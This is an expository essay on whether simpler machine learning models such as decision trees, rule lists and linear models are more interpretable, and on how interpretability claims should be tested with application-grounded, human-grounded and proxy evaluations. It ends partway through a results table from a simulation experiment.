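# Are simpler models more interpretable, and how should interpretability be evaluated?

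## What interpretability means and why simple models are thought to have it

A machine learning model is a function fitted to past data that turns inputs (such as a patient's age and blood pressure) into a prediction (such as the chance that the patient will die). Some models fit on an index card, while others contain billions of numbers. People who rely on a prediction often want to know how the model arrived at it, and researchers call the property that makes this possible interpretability. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a widely used definition: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".

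Many people believe that simple models have this property and large ones lack it. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey of the field, ranks rule sets, decision trees and linear models as the most interpretable families because they are simple. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for such models rather than black boxes, whose workings the user cannot see or cannot follow.

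The belief that simple models are interpretable may well be right, but few researchers test it. Doshi-Velez and Kim write that researchers usually declare a class of models interpretable and then publish an algorithm that finds good members of that class. They describe the standard of proof as roughly that you'll know it when you see it. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025), for example, treats a tree as interpretable once its designer has limited its inputs, nodes and depth.

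### The models

A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built one to predict apartment prices in a New York neighbourhood. It adds $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot, then subtracts $260,000, so the predicted price of a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom is $840,000. Logistic regression, which doctors often use, is a linear model with an extra step that converts the total into a probability.

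A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the inputs. Molnar explains in *Decision trees* that each question splits the data at some cutoff, and each end point (a leaf) predicts the average outcome of the training cases that landed there. The ten apartments that participants practised on in the New York experiment are enough to build a small tree. Its first question is whether the apartment has more than one bathroom. If it does, the tree predicts $2,450,000. If not, the next question is whether the apartment is larger than 700 square feet, and the tree predicts about $868,000 if it is and $681,000 if it isn't.

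A rule list is a chain of if-then statements that the user reads from the top, stopping at the first one that applies. Letham, Rudin and colleagues (2015), in *Interpretable classifiers using rules and Bayesian analysis*, give one for the passengers of the Titanic. Adult men had a 21% chance of survival; otherwise, third-class passengers had 44%; otherwise, first-class passengers had 96%; everyone else had 88%. The 44% covers only women and children in third class, because the first rule has already removed the men. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, object that this ordering makes the lower rules harder to understand than they look, since the third rule applies only when the first two do not.

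Their alternative, the decision set, leaves the rules unordered, so each one applies independently of the others. For example, a rule might predict lung cancer if a patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is 50 or over. But a case may match no rule, or several rules that disagree, so the designer has to add a default answer and a way of breaking ties. In Lakkaraju and colleagues' experiments, these additions settled a fair share of cases, between 14% and 22%.

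Generalized additive models keep the addition of a linear model but replace each weight with a curve:

$$g(E[y]) = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j)$$

Here $E[y]$ is the expected outcome, $g$ is a fixed function that sets the scale (log odds, for a probability), $\beta_0$ is a baseline, and $f_j$ is the curve for input $x_j$. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues fitted such a model to the risk of dying from pneumonia. A reader can see on one small graph that the curve for age stays near −0.25 until 50 and climbs to about 0.35 by 85. The model has 56 terms in all, including some for pairs of inputs, which are drawn as heat maps. The same team's model for hospital readmission has more than 4,000 terms.

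A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of many trees. The blog essay *model depth as panacea and obfuscator* describes a typical ensemble built by XGBoost, a popular program, as having about a hundred trees, each three questions deep, which is more than anyone could keep in mind at once. The essay attributes this difficulty to the way inputs interact inside each tree. If every tree had only one question, the ensemble would be an additive model, and it would be readable however many trees it had, because one could sum the effects of each input into a graph.

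Neural networks consist of layers of units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes it through a simple non-linear function. A toy network with eight inputs, one layer of ten units and one output has 101 adjustable numbers. Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) note in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* that working networks have millions, and commercial ones billions.

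Experts who rank the interpretability of these models by eye disagree. Gambhir and colleagues place ensembles of decision trees among the more interpretable, "simple" machine learning models, while Caruana and colleagues use an ensemble of 1,000 boosted trees as their example of an unintelligible model.

### What interpretability is for

Many systems work well without interpretability, and Doshi-Velez and Kim give ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as examples. In such cases, either a bad output does little harm or people have studied the problem so thoroughly that they trust the system despite its flaws. They argue that interpretability is needed when the problem is incompletely formulated, meaning that the objective leaves out something important that nobody can simply add. For example, an engineer cannot list every situation in which a self-driving car might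 fail. A lender may want a fair model but have only an abstract notion of fairness. A clinical system may optimize cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug.

They distinguish incompleteness from uncertainty. An estimate of a missile's position can be uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and reason with it. Incompleteness produces a bias of unknown size, and an explanation is one way to reveal that bias.

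Caruana and colleagues recount the standard illustration, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression (AUC measures how well a model ranks patients by risk; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). But the project also tested a system that learned readable rules, and one rule was that patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying.

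This was a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A model that used the pattern to send asthmatics home would have been dangerous. Ordinary accuracy testing could not have revealed the problem. The asthmatics in the test data had usually received the same intensive care, so the asthma rule would have improved the model's score. More data would not have helped either, because the data recorded risk under the usual treatment and the hospitals needed to know the risk without it.

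The team assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern, and they knew several ways to repair it. But they worried that the networks might have learned similar patterns that they could not see, perhaps one about pregnant women, so they chose logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the team could correct this by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

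People sometimes draw too much from this story. The simple models had the error too, but their simplicity made it visible, and it helped that any doctor would find the rule absurd. About twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues fitted their additive model to one of the project's datasets and found the asthma pattern again. They also found that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk, and they suspected the same cause. The original project had not recognized either of these two patterns, although it had readable models. The case shows that experts can sometimes catch a mistake by reading a model, but not how often they would miss one.

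### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) examines what people mean by the common claim that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. If they mean that people can see how a linear model works, which Lipton calls transparency, it matters whether the claim is about the whole model, its parts, or the procedure that trained it.

A model as a whole is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation that leads to the prediction. This sense of interpretability is the closest to "simple", but it can refer to either the size of the model or the work needed for one prediction, and the two can grow at very different rates. A balanced tree of depth 10 has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ leaves, yet any one prediction takes ten comparisons. At depth 20, it has over a million leaves,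 and a prediction takes twenty comparisons. In a linear model, every prediction uses every weight, so the work grows with the size of the model.

| Model | Size | Work for one prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 2 inputs | 3 numbers | 2 multiplications and a sum |
| Linear, 4,000 inputs | 4,001 numbers | 4,000 multiplications and a sum |
| Balanced tree, depth 10 | 1,023 questions, 1,024 leaves | 10 comparisons |
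| Ensemble of 100 full trees, depth 3 | 700 questions, 800 leaves | 300 comparisons and a sum |
| Neural network, 8 inputs and 10 middle units | 101 numbers | 90 multiplications, plus sums and 10 non-linear steps |

Lipton concludes that linear models, rule systems and trees are not automatically interpretable. With enough inputs, rules or levels, any of them can be less transparent than a compact neural network. In the table, the linear model with 4,000 inputs is larger than the toy network and requires more work. The deep tree is also larger than the network but requires much less work. The choice of measure can therefore decide the result, so anyone who compares models of different types has to state what they are counting.

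The argument compares large models of one type with small models of another, so it does not challenge the common belief that a shallow tree is easier to interpret than a deep one. Even within a type, though, removing parts does not always help. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) studies how hard it is for a computer to answer standard questions about an ensemble, such as which inputs were enough to fix the output. Using fewer decision trees makes the computation easier, but with linear models it is already intractable for an ensemble of two, unless the number of inputs is also limited. This result is about algorithms rather than human readers, but it shows that the effect of simplifying a model depends heavily on which parts are removed.

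Lipton's second sense of interpretability, decomposability, requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Someone with a calculator could work through the toy network's ninety multiplications and still have no idea what the fourth unit is for. A tree node labelled "diastolic blood pressure over 150" meets the requirement, but a model built on anonymous or heavily processed inputs does not, however short it is. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (2025) makes the same point about trees that assign people to treatments, where a threshold on a transformed variable may mean nothing to the official who has to apply it.

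Readers can misinterpret a model's weights even when its inputs are familiar. Lipton observes that the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' larger apartment model, with eight inputs, gave a negative weight to the total number of rooms because bedrooms and bathrooms already had their own weights. That weight is correct as part of the sum, but a reader who takes it as a fact about apartments will conclude that extra rooms make an apartment cheaper.

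The third sense, algorithmic transparency, concerns training. Fitting a linear model provably converges to a unique solution, but deep networks had no such guarantee when Lipton wrote. This guarantee is useful to an engineer who must retrain a model automatically on new data, but it does very little for a doctor, since a linear model can have it and still use 4,000 inputs, too many for a person to follow.

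Researchers still use "interpretability" for all three senses. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared sixteen methods that they class as interpretable and labelled each with the sense that mainly applies. They labelled trees as simulatable, linear and additive models as decomposable, and k-nearest neighbours, which predicts from the most similar past cases, as algorithmically transparent. Because they found no generally accepted metric for interpretability, they did not try to measure it directly and used sparsity and tree size as structural proxies.

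### What "more interpretable" could mean for people

Transparency is a property of a model, but most people who say that simpler models are more interpretable also have in mind some benefit to users. They could mean at least four different benefits.

Calling a model interpretable could mean that people can predict what it will do. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (2026) finds that most authors define interpretability only informally, and several of the definitions it collects amount to this ability, which is easy to quantify. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, defines the usefulness of an explanation as the probability that a person who has it correctly guesses the model's behaviour, minus that probability for a person who doesn't. One could test a claim about simplicity by comparing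 how well people guess the behaviour of a simple model and a complex one.

They could also mean that people can correct the model's mistakes. The same survey measures this with the same subtraction, but counts corrected errors instead of correct guesses. The pneumonia story is about this claim, which is easy to confuse with the claim about prediction. For example, the New York formula prices a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms and 726 square feet at $1,516,000. Someone who works out that figure has predicted the model's output perfectly, but may not notice that nobody would pay so much extra for two spare bathrooms. The arithmetic might even distract them from noticing.

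A third possible meaning is that people accept the model's reasons. Researchers can test this by asking people which of two explanations is better. Acceptance may matter a great deal to a hospital that wants its doctors to use a model, but it is weak evidence of understanding. Lipton warns that someone who optimizes explanations to please people may produce, intentionally or not, plausible but misleading ones. He compares these to college admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" hides racial or gender discrimination.

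Finally, the claim could be that the model helps people do their own work better, as when doctors make better diagnoses or lawyers find more cases of discrimination. Most buyers want a model for this reason. This claim can be true even when the other claims are false, since an opaque model may improve a doctor's diagnoses through its accuracy alone. To attribute an improvement to simplicity, one has to compare models that are equally accurate.

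Doshi-Velez and Kim sort tests of interpretability by whether they involve real users doing real tasks, people doing simplified tasks, or no people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues argue that interpretability is a latent property that nobody can measure directly. A designer can change things that may influence it, such as the number of inputs, whether users see the weights, or the layout of the screen. An experimenter can record things it may affect, such as how well people simulate the model, how closely they follow it, and whether they catch its errors. The experimenter then infers interpretability from the link between the two. On this view, simplicity is one factor that may influence interpretability, and experiments must determine its effect.

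Gambhir and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that interpretability is mainly a feature of a model's form. In their view, Newton's law of gravity is equally interpretable whatever the value of the gravitational constant, and they liken interpretability to the length of a model's shortest description. If that is right, counting a model's parts comes close to measuring its interpretability directly. Yet they also write that the designer or user decides what they can interpret, and that readers should not treat the paper's ranking of models as definitive. If interpretability depends that much on the user, it is hard to see how to settle a disagreement such as the one over tree ensembles without observing users.

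The behavioural view treats interpretability as one latent property, but the outcomes may not improve together. If a simpler model is easier to predict but no easier to correct, calling it "more interpretable" would hide the second finding, which is the more important one. It would be better to report the two outcomes separately.

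## Choosing the kind of evaluation a claim needs

Testing whether people can predict a model's output requires a different experiment from testing whether the model helps doctors. Doshi-Velez and Kim want interpretability researchers to match the evaluation to the claim, as is the norm elsewhere in machine learning. For example, researchers show that a game-playing program can beat a strong human player, but they test a general learning method on many datasets. Doshi-Velez and Kim call their three kinds of evaluation application-grounded, human-grounded and functionally grounded.

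### Application-grounded evaluation

In an application-grounded evaluation, the intended users do their real job with the model's help. Doctors might diagnose patients while the experimenter records how many diagnoses are correct. If the whole job takes too long, the doctors can do part of it, which also makes them easier to recruit. The measure depends on the application and could be errors caught, facts discovered or discrimination avoided. A system that gives homework hints succeeds if students do better on a later test.

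Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the model's explanations with explanations that people write for each other. This baseline shows how good the explanations are by human standards, but it cannot separate the effect of an explanation from the effect of an accurate prediction. Separating them requires one group of participants who work without the model and another who see its predictions without explanations. Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) used both control groups in *OpenHEXAI*, a free toolkit for running such experiments online.

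Experts' time is expensive, and a result about doctors treating pneumonia may not apply to radiologists or lawyers. But an experiment with experts directly tests whether the model helps them, which is what the buyer wants, though it may not show why.

Using experts does not guarantee a useful measure, either. *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning* (2025) gives the example of a study that examined how explanations affected clinicians' trust in the system they used to diagnose COVID-19 from CT images. More trust leads to better diagnoses only if the system is right in the cases where the clinicians would otherwise have overruled it.

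### Human-grounded evaluation

In a human-grounded evaluation, ordinary people do a simplified version of the real task that keeps its essential features. This suits general questions, such as which explanations people understand best when they have very little time, because the experimenter can hold everything else constant.

Testing with people can also be cheap. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) paid online workers $1.40 for five to eight minutes and put the cost of testing one explanation method in one scenario at about $50. But some tasks give such noisy results that they need far more participants, which raises the cost steeply. Ma and colleagues budgeted $2,000 for 371 participants, who judged either loan applicants or whether released prisoners would reoffend. They calculated from the results that a reliable comparison of their six conditions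 would need 154 people on the loan task and 22,395 on the reoffending task. At the same cost per person, that is about $830 and $120,000, so it is worth running a pilot before promising a result.

Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest three tasks. The easiest to run is binary forced choice, in which people see two explanations and pick the better one. It measures whether people accept an explanation, and the result depends heavily on the other explanation shown. Suh, Hurley and colleagues found studies in which the competing explanation had grammatical errors or logical flaws (*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, 2025).

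In forward simulation, participants get an explanation and an input and predict the model's output. With a decision tree, they might get a patient's record and the printed tree and say what risk the tree predicts. An answer is correct if it matches the model's output, even when the model is wrong about the patient. An explanation from a separate method can reveal the model's output, so Colin and colleagues showed explanations only while participants were learning and removed them for the test.

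In counterfactual simulation, participants also see the output and say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. For example, they might say which of the patient's measurements would have to be different for the tree to predict a low risk. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) used an easier version, in which participants said whether a given change to the input would change whether a recommendation was correct.

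*A constraints-based approach to fully interpretable neural networks for detecting learner behaviors* (2025) points out that both simulation tasks have an advantage over application-grounded tests because they can test whether an explanation is faithful to the model as well as whether people understand it. Someone who relies on an unfaithful explanation will give wrong answers in a simulation task, but forced choice does not check for faithfulness in this way.

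The baseline is usually a group that sees the same inputs and outputs with no explanation. Colin and colleagues added a group that saw an irrelevant explanation, a map of the parts of each picture that naturally catch the eye. If that group improves too, the benefit may come from having something extra to look at. Even a well-controlled result applies only to the simplified task, and whether success there predicts success at real work has to be tested separately.

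### Functionally grounded evaluation

A functionally grounded evaluation measures a proxy for interpretability, such as the number of rules in a model, without human participants. The researcher compares its value for different methods on the same data. This takes little time and needs no ethics approval, so they can compare thousands of variants.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider proxy evaluations most appropriate after experiments with people have validated the proxy. Once experiments have shown that people can use a class of models, a researcher can reasonably report a more accurate model of that class, or a sparser one if sparsity has been shown to help. They also allow proxies when a method is too immature to test on people or when testing would be unethical, but in those cases the proxy is a stopgap and does not show that anyone understands the model.

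This rule is strict because an experiment validates a proxy only for the range, task and audience it tested. If people follow trees with five leaves better than trees with fifty, three leaves may still be no better than five, and the result may not hold for someone in a hurry. *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that sparsity mattered more for predicting a model's output when participants were under time pressure. *Position* (2026) therefore proposes that researchers treat the value of properties such as sparsity and stability as a hypothesis and test it against people's performance on the specific task.

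### One claim at three levels

Suppose developers claim that a decision tree of depth 4 helps doctors identify pneumonia patients at high risk of dying. Such a tree has at most 16 leaves, and reaching one takes at most four questions about the patient. The table gives a test of the claim at each level of evaluation.

| Evaluation | Hypothesis | Measure | Comparison | Result that would refute it |
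|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Doctors who use the tree find more of the high-risk patients | Share of high-risk patients flagged, and number of false alarms | Doctors with no model; doctors with scores from an equally accurate black box | No worthwhile gain over doctors with no model, or a gain only through more false alarms |
| Human-grounded | People can work out this tree's predictions better than a larger tree's | Correct answers about new patients, and time taken | An equally accurate tree of depth 8 | People do as well or better with the larger tree |
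| Functionally grounded | A new algorithm finds more accurate trees of depth 4 | AUC on patients outside the training data | A standard tree algorithm with the same depth limit | The AUC is no higher |

Only the application-grounded evaluation tests the developers' claim. If doctors using black-box scores do as well in that evaluation as doctors using the tree, the tree's simplicity has shown no measurable benefit.

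The developers also have to decide which patients count as high-risk. Deaths in hospital records would be a poor standard, because asthmatics received intensive care and so seldom died. A doctor who correctly flagged an asthmatic would often be marked wrong, and doctors would score better by following the asthma rule. It would be safer to have a panel of specialists judge each case without seeing the tree.

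A small study that finds no difference does not refute a claimed improvement. The developers should state in advance the smallest improvement worth having, then recruit enough doctors to be able to rule it out. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise from 80% to 85% in the share of high-risk patients flagged requires about 900 judgments of high-risk patients per group. That is 45 doctors per group if each sees 20 such patients, and more in practice, because judgments by the same doctor tend to be similar.

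The human-grounded test is much easier to run, since participants can follow a printed tree without knowing any medicine. If they struggle only with the larger tree, the developers can say that the smaller one is easier to follow. But doctors might follow the smaller tree perfectly and still learn nothing new about their patients.

At the functionally grounded level, the claim is about an algorithm and no longer about doctors. A higher AUC is evidence that the trees will help doctors only if earlier experiments have shown that doctors can use trees of this size.

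### The matrix of tasks and methods

Testing every model with every group of users would never end, so Doshi-Velez and Kim propose a way to generalize. They imagine a matrix with a row for each real task and a column for each method, where each cell records how well people did that task with that method. For example, one cell would record how well US doctors identified pneumonia patients under 30 with the help of decision trees of depth less than 4.

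A standard technique called matrix factorization could then look for a few hidden factors behind the results. It approximates each cell as

$$M_{ij} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{r} u_{ik}\, v_{jk}$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the performance of method $j$ on task $i$, $u_{ik}$ is how much the task depends on factor $k$, $v_{jk}$ is how much of that factor the method supplies, and $r$ is the number of factors. Film recommendation works in a similar way: a service can guess whether someone will like a film from a few hidden traits of viewers and films. If the approach worked here, it could predict which methods suit a new task before anyone tested them on it.

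The technique does not label the factors, so researchers would have to guess what each one means and check. Doshi-Velez and Kim guess that tasks differ in whether the user needs to understand the whole model or one decision, which part of the problem is incompletely specified and how badly, how much time the user has, and what the user already knows. They suggest that methods differ in the kind and number of cognitive chunks (groups of items that a person handles as one unit), how these are organized and combined, and how uncertainty is presented. Some of these guesses count against a general rule that simpler is better. For example, Doshi-Velez and Kim expect that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know to a smaller, more opaque one.

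Nobody seems to have built the full matrix, with experts doing real work in every cell. The experiment by Colin and colleagues perhaps comes closest. It had 1,150 participants and used three tasks to test six methods that highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model. In the first task, the model used the background to distinguish huskies from wolves. In the second, it classified leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart. In the third, it misclassified half of a set of ordinary photographs. Each cell shows participants' accuracy at predicting the model's output after training with explanations, divided by their accuracy after training without them, so 1 means no benefit.

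| Task | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM | Occlusion | Gradient × Input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 1.06 | 1.15 | 1.20 | 1.34 | 1.22 | 1.06 |
| Leaves | 1.13 | 1.11 | 1.13 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.05 |
| Photographs | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Grad-CAM was the best method for the huskies and the worst for the photographs, where no method helped. This supports the idea that tasks have different needs, but it cannot identify those needs, because three factors can reproduce any three-row table exactly. The participants were also online workers, and the table has no results for simple models because every column is a method for explaining a black box.

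Ma and colleagues tested a smaller grid of four explanation methods and two tasks, and also found large differences between tasks. On the loan task, people who saw explanations from SHAP, a method that scores each input's contribution, were 76% accurate, against 62% for people who saw only the predictions. On the reoffending task, the figures were 57% and 55%.

The matrix would be difficult to fill in from published studies. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies that found inconsistent results on trust, understanding and performance, and attributed them mainly to differences in how researchers ran the evaluations. Two cells filled in from different studies might therefore differ because the studies used different questionnaires.

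Some researchers have studied the factors directly, without first building the matrix. Lage and colleagues, who include both Doshi-Velez and Kim, recruited 900 people to use decision sets that recommended either meals or medicines to imaginary aliens. They varied the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and the number of repeated terms. The analysis included only the 367 people who passed the practice questions. New concepts slowed these participants more than repeated terms did, and the trends were similar across all the tasks and in both domains. This gives some support to the hope for general principles, but it was not a hard test, because the two domains had the same logical structure with different words. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) goes further by making the identification of an application's factors a separate step, and then using the results to guide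 the design of the algorithm.

### Two other frameworks

*Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) gives three criteria for a good interpretation, rather than classifying evaluations by who does the testing. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the real relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the interpretation captures what the model has learned. An interpretation is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into the problem they care about, so a patient and a biologist may need different interpretations of the same genetic model. A new method counts as progress if it improves at least one criterion without unduly harming the others.

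This framework puts more weight on the model's accuracy. Doshi-Velez and Kim think human-grounded tests should ideally ignore whether predictions are correct, but Murdoch and colleagues warn that what people learn from an inaccurate model is unlikely to be true. They cite the lawsuit over Harvard admissions. The university's analysts had fitted a logistic regression with a weight of −0.418 for being Asian and not low-income, which suggested a penalty. An expert for Harvard then accounted for certain other variables and found no significant effect. Both models were of a readable type, and the dispute was about which described admissions correctly.

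Murdoch and colleagues also credit trees and rule lists with very high descriptive accuracy "due to their simplicity", without asking for a test. They are right in the sense that a printed tree is the model itself, so it describes the model exactly. But their definition of a simulatable model requires that its intended audience can reason through its entire decision process, and by Doshi-Velez and Kim's standard, someone has to check that with the audience.

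Murdoch and colleagues also disagree with Doshi-Velez and Kim about the best evidence that a method is useful. For Murdoch and colleagues, the strongest evidence is using the method to solve a real problem, as when biologists used one to identify gene interactions in fruit fly embryos with 80% accuracy. They rank studies of online workers lower because the participants are not the intended audience. Doshi-Velez and Kim would agree about the audience, but they ask for an experiment with a baseline. Without one, it is hard to know whether the biologists needed an interpretable method to find those interactions.

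Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, argue that interpretability is not binary. They list twelve properties of a good explanation and recommend measuring as many as possible.

| What the property concerns | Properties |
|---|---|
| Content | Correctness (true to the model), completeness (covers the model's behaviour), consistency (same explanation for the same input), continuity (similar explanations for similar inputs), contrastivity (answers "why not?" questions), covariate complexity (how complex its features and their interactions are) |
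| Presentation | Compactness (size), composition (format and organization), confidence (includes a measure of certainty) |
| User | Context (relevant to the user's needs), coherence (agrees with what the user knows and believes), controllability (open to the user's corrections) |

Compactness is only one of the twelve properties, and Nauta and colleagues note that it has to be balanced against completeness. A model with fewer parts is more compact by definition, but it could be worse on other properties.

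Nauta and colleagues also give automated measures a larger role than the three-level scheme does. They collect arguments that user studies can mislead, because people may favour simple explanations that match their expectations and reject an accurate explanation of a model that has learned nonsense. If so, simple models will score higher on forced-choice tests whether or not people understand them better.

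Separating correctness from understanding resolves much of this disagreement. A computer can check whether an explanation is true to a model, for example by scrambling the model's parameters and seeing whether the explanation changes. If it doesn't, the explanation is wrong, whatever people think of it. But no calculation can show that people understand an explanation, so proxies for understanding still need to be validated with people. A faithful explanation also may not be useful. Colin and colleagues found that none of the usual faithfulness scores predicted which methods would help people.

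A small tree or rule list is its own explanation, so the explanation's correctness needs no separate test. The properties left to test mostly involve a reader, and automated scores are weakest at measuring these. For instance, *EXCODER* (2026) measures coherence by how much different explanation methods agree, but two methods can agree on an explanation that every user would find absurd.

### How often researchers test with people

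Nauta and colleagues reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third relied only on examples that looked convincing, and 22% included a user study. Of the papers with a user study, 23% tested domain experts, or about 16 of the 312.

Suh and colleagues found a much lower figure for the field as a whole. They searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers from the past decade with terms such as "explainable AI" in the title or abstract. Only 253 of these also had terms that suggested human involvement. The team read those papers and excluded 16 as off topic. Of the remaining 237, 128 reported a human study, which is 0.7% of the original 18,254.

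This figure is better treated as a minimum than an estimate, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. To pass the filter, an abstract had to contain a word such as "human" or "user" just before a word such as "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The filter did not include "study", "participants", "survey" or "crowdsourcing", so it would miss an abstract mentioning "a user study with 40 participants". It also missed any paper that reports its experiment only in the main text.

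The initial search found 18,254 papers but still missed two large experiments with people, one by Colin and colleagues and one by Lage and colleagues, because neither paper uses a term like "explainable" or "interpretable" close to "AI" or "machine learning" in its title or abstract. The search also excluded workshop papers, reviews and papers not in English.

Other counts suggest that 128 is far too low. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024) found 52 publications with user studies of saliency maps alone, and the percentages in Nauta and colleagues' review imply nearly 70 papers with user studies at just twelve conferences. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would bring the rate to only 7%. They acknowledge that some of the 18,254 papers, such as those that use explanations for scientific discovery, may not need a broad test with people. Leaving these out would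 raise the rate.

Their result for the papers they did read is more reliable. Of the 237 papers whose abstracts suggested human involvement, 109 (46%) had not tested their method on anyone. Some of these had compared explanations with human-labelled data, and others argued that the method was explainable by design and needed no test. Of the 128 that reported a study, 13 didn't give the number of participants, and several had only two or three experts. Many of the studies simply asked people whether they found the system explainable.

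## Testing whether people can predict what a model will do

People who say they find a model explainable may still be wrong about what it will do. A simulation test checks this by asking them to predict the model's output. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, base their definition of comprehensibility on this kind of test. They call one model more comprehensible than another if people make fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases drawn at random from the same task.

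A high score doesn't mean the model is good. As Fürnkranz and colleagues point out, anyone can understand and apply a model that gives every case the same answer. This is another reason to compare models that are equally accurate.

### Setting up the test

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulation test with 1,000 people recruited online. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. Researchers also give simulation tests to language models, as a cheap substitute for people.

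The team trained the models on artificial data with two to five inputs. Every model was 100% accurate on such simple data, so none had an advantage in accuracy. Artificial data also stop participants from answering from what they already know, which is why Lage and colleagues invented their aliens. Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, used real data about mushrooms but replaced the labels "edible" and "poisonous" with "Type 1" and "Type 2".

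Participants answered two yes-or-no questions about each model. They first worked out its output for a given input. Then one input value changed slightly, for example from −85 to −89, and they had to give the new output. Slack and colleagues call this task "what if" explainability.

Researchers have to choose the inputs so that guessing gives a known score. For each model and dataset, the team picked eight pairs of inputs. The right answer was "yes" for half of the original inputs and half of the changed ones, and the output changed in half of the pairs. Someone who tossed a coin, always said "yes" or always repeated their first answer would be right about 50% of the time.

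Without this balancing, scores can be very misleading, because if a tree predicts low risk for 90% of pneumonia patients, someone who has never seen the tree can score 90% on a random sample by always answering "low". However, Fürnkranz and colleagues' definition uses random cases, and a score on balanced inputs doesn't show how often people would be right about ordinary patients. A software error may also have upset the balance slightly in this experiment. It ended the survey early for anyone who drew either of two particular inputs, out of the eight for one of the trees, so the results don't include those two.

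Recording time as well as accuracy is important because people can trade one for the other. When Lage and colleagues tried time limits in a pilot, accuracy fell sharply because participants would rather submit something than run out of time. In the main experiments, they told participants to put accuracy first and speed second. They analysed times for correct answers only, and subtracted each participant's average time so that slow readers would not distort the comparison.

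Some people rush through online experiments for the money, so experimenters need to set a rule in advance for excluding them. Slack and colleagues included a simple addition problem and asked participants at the end whether they had really tried, promising to pay them either way. They kept 930 of 1,000 participants. Other teams lost far more people because they screened with questions about the explanations. Lage and colleagues excluded 59% of their recruits, nearly all for failing practice questions, and Rawshan and colleagues turned away about 300 people to get 340 participants.

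Screening on comprehension removes careless participants, but it also removes people who tried and did not understand. Experimenters should count those people as failures when they assess interpretability. An attention check unrelated to the model avoids this problem. Experimenters who do screen on comprehension should report how many people failed for each type of model, because a screen that is harder to pass for one type would leave that group with more able participants.

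Finally, the experimenter should register the hypotheses before collecting data. Slack and colleagues registered two hypotheses, that people would take longer and that they would make more mistakes as a model needed more operations to produce an output. They did not register the comparison between types of model, but they corrected their results for 28 statistical tests, and the main differences were much too large to be explained by selective reporting.

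### Trees, logistic regression and a small neural network

Participants saw the tree as a flow chart. For logistic regression, they used a worksheet to multiply each input by its weight, add the results and a constant, and put the total into a formula. They answered "yes" if the result was at least 0.5. For the network, they filled in the same kind of worksheet for every unit, with one page per layer.

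To interpret the scores, one has to correct them for guessing. Suppose a share $k$ of participants works out the answer and the rest guess, with probability $c$ of being right. The share of correct answers is then $p = k + (1-k)c$, which gives

$$k = \frac{p - c}{1 - c}$$

For simulating the tree, $p$ is 717/930, or 77%, and $c$ is 50%, so $k$ is 54%. For getting both questions right, $c$ is 25%. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 930, followed by the corrected share.

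| Model | Simulation | Corrected | "What if" | Corrected | Both right | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 54% | 719 (77%) | 55% | 594 (64%) | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 27% | 579 (62%) | 25% | 425 (46%) | 28% |
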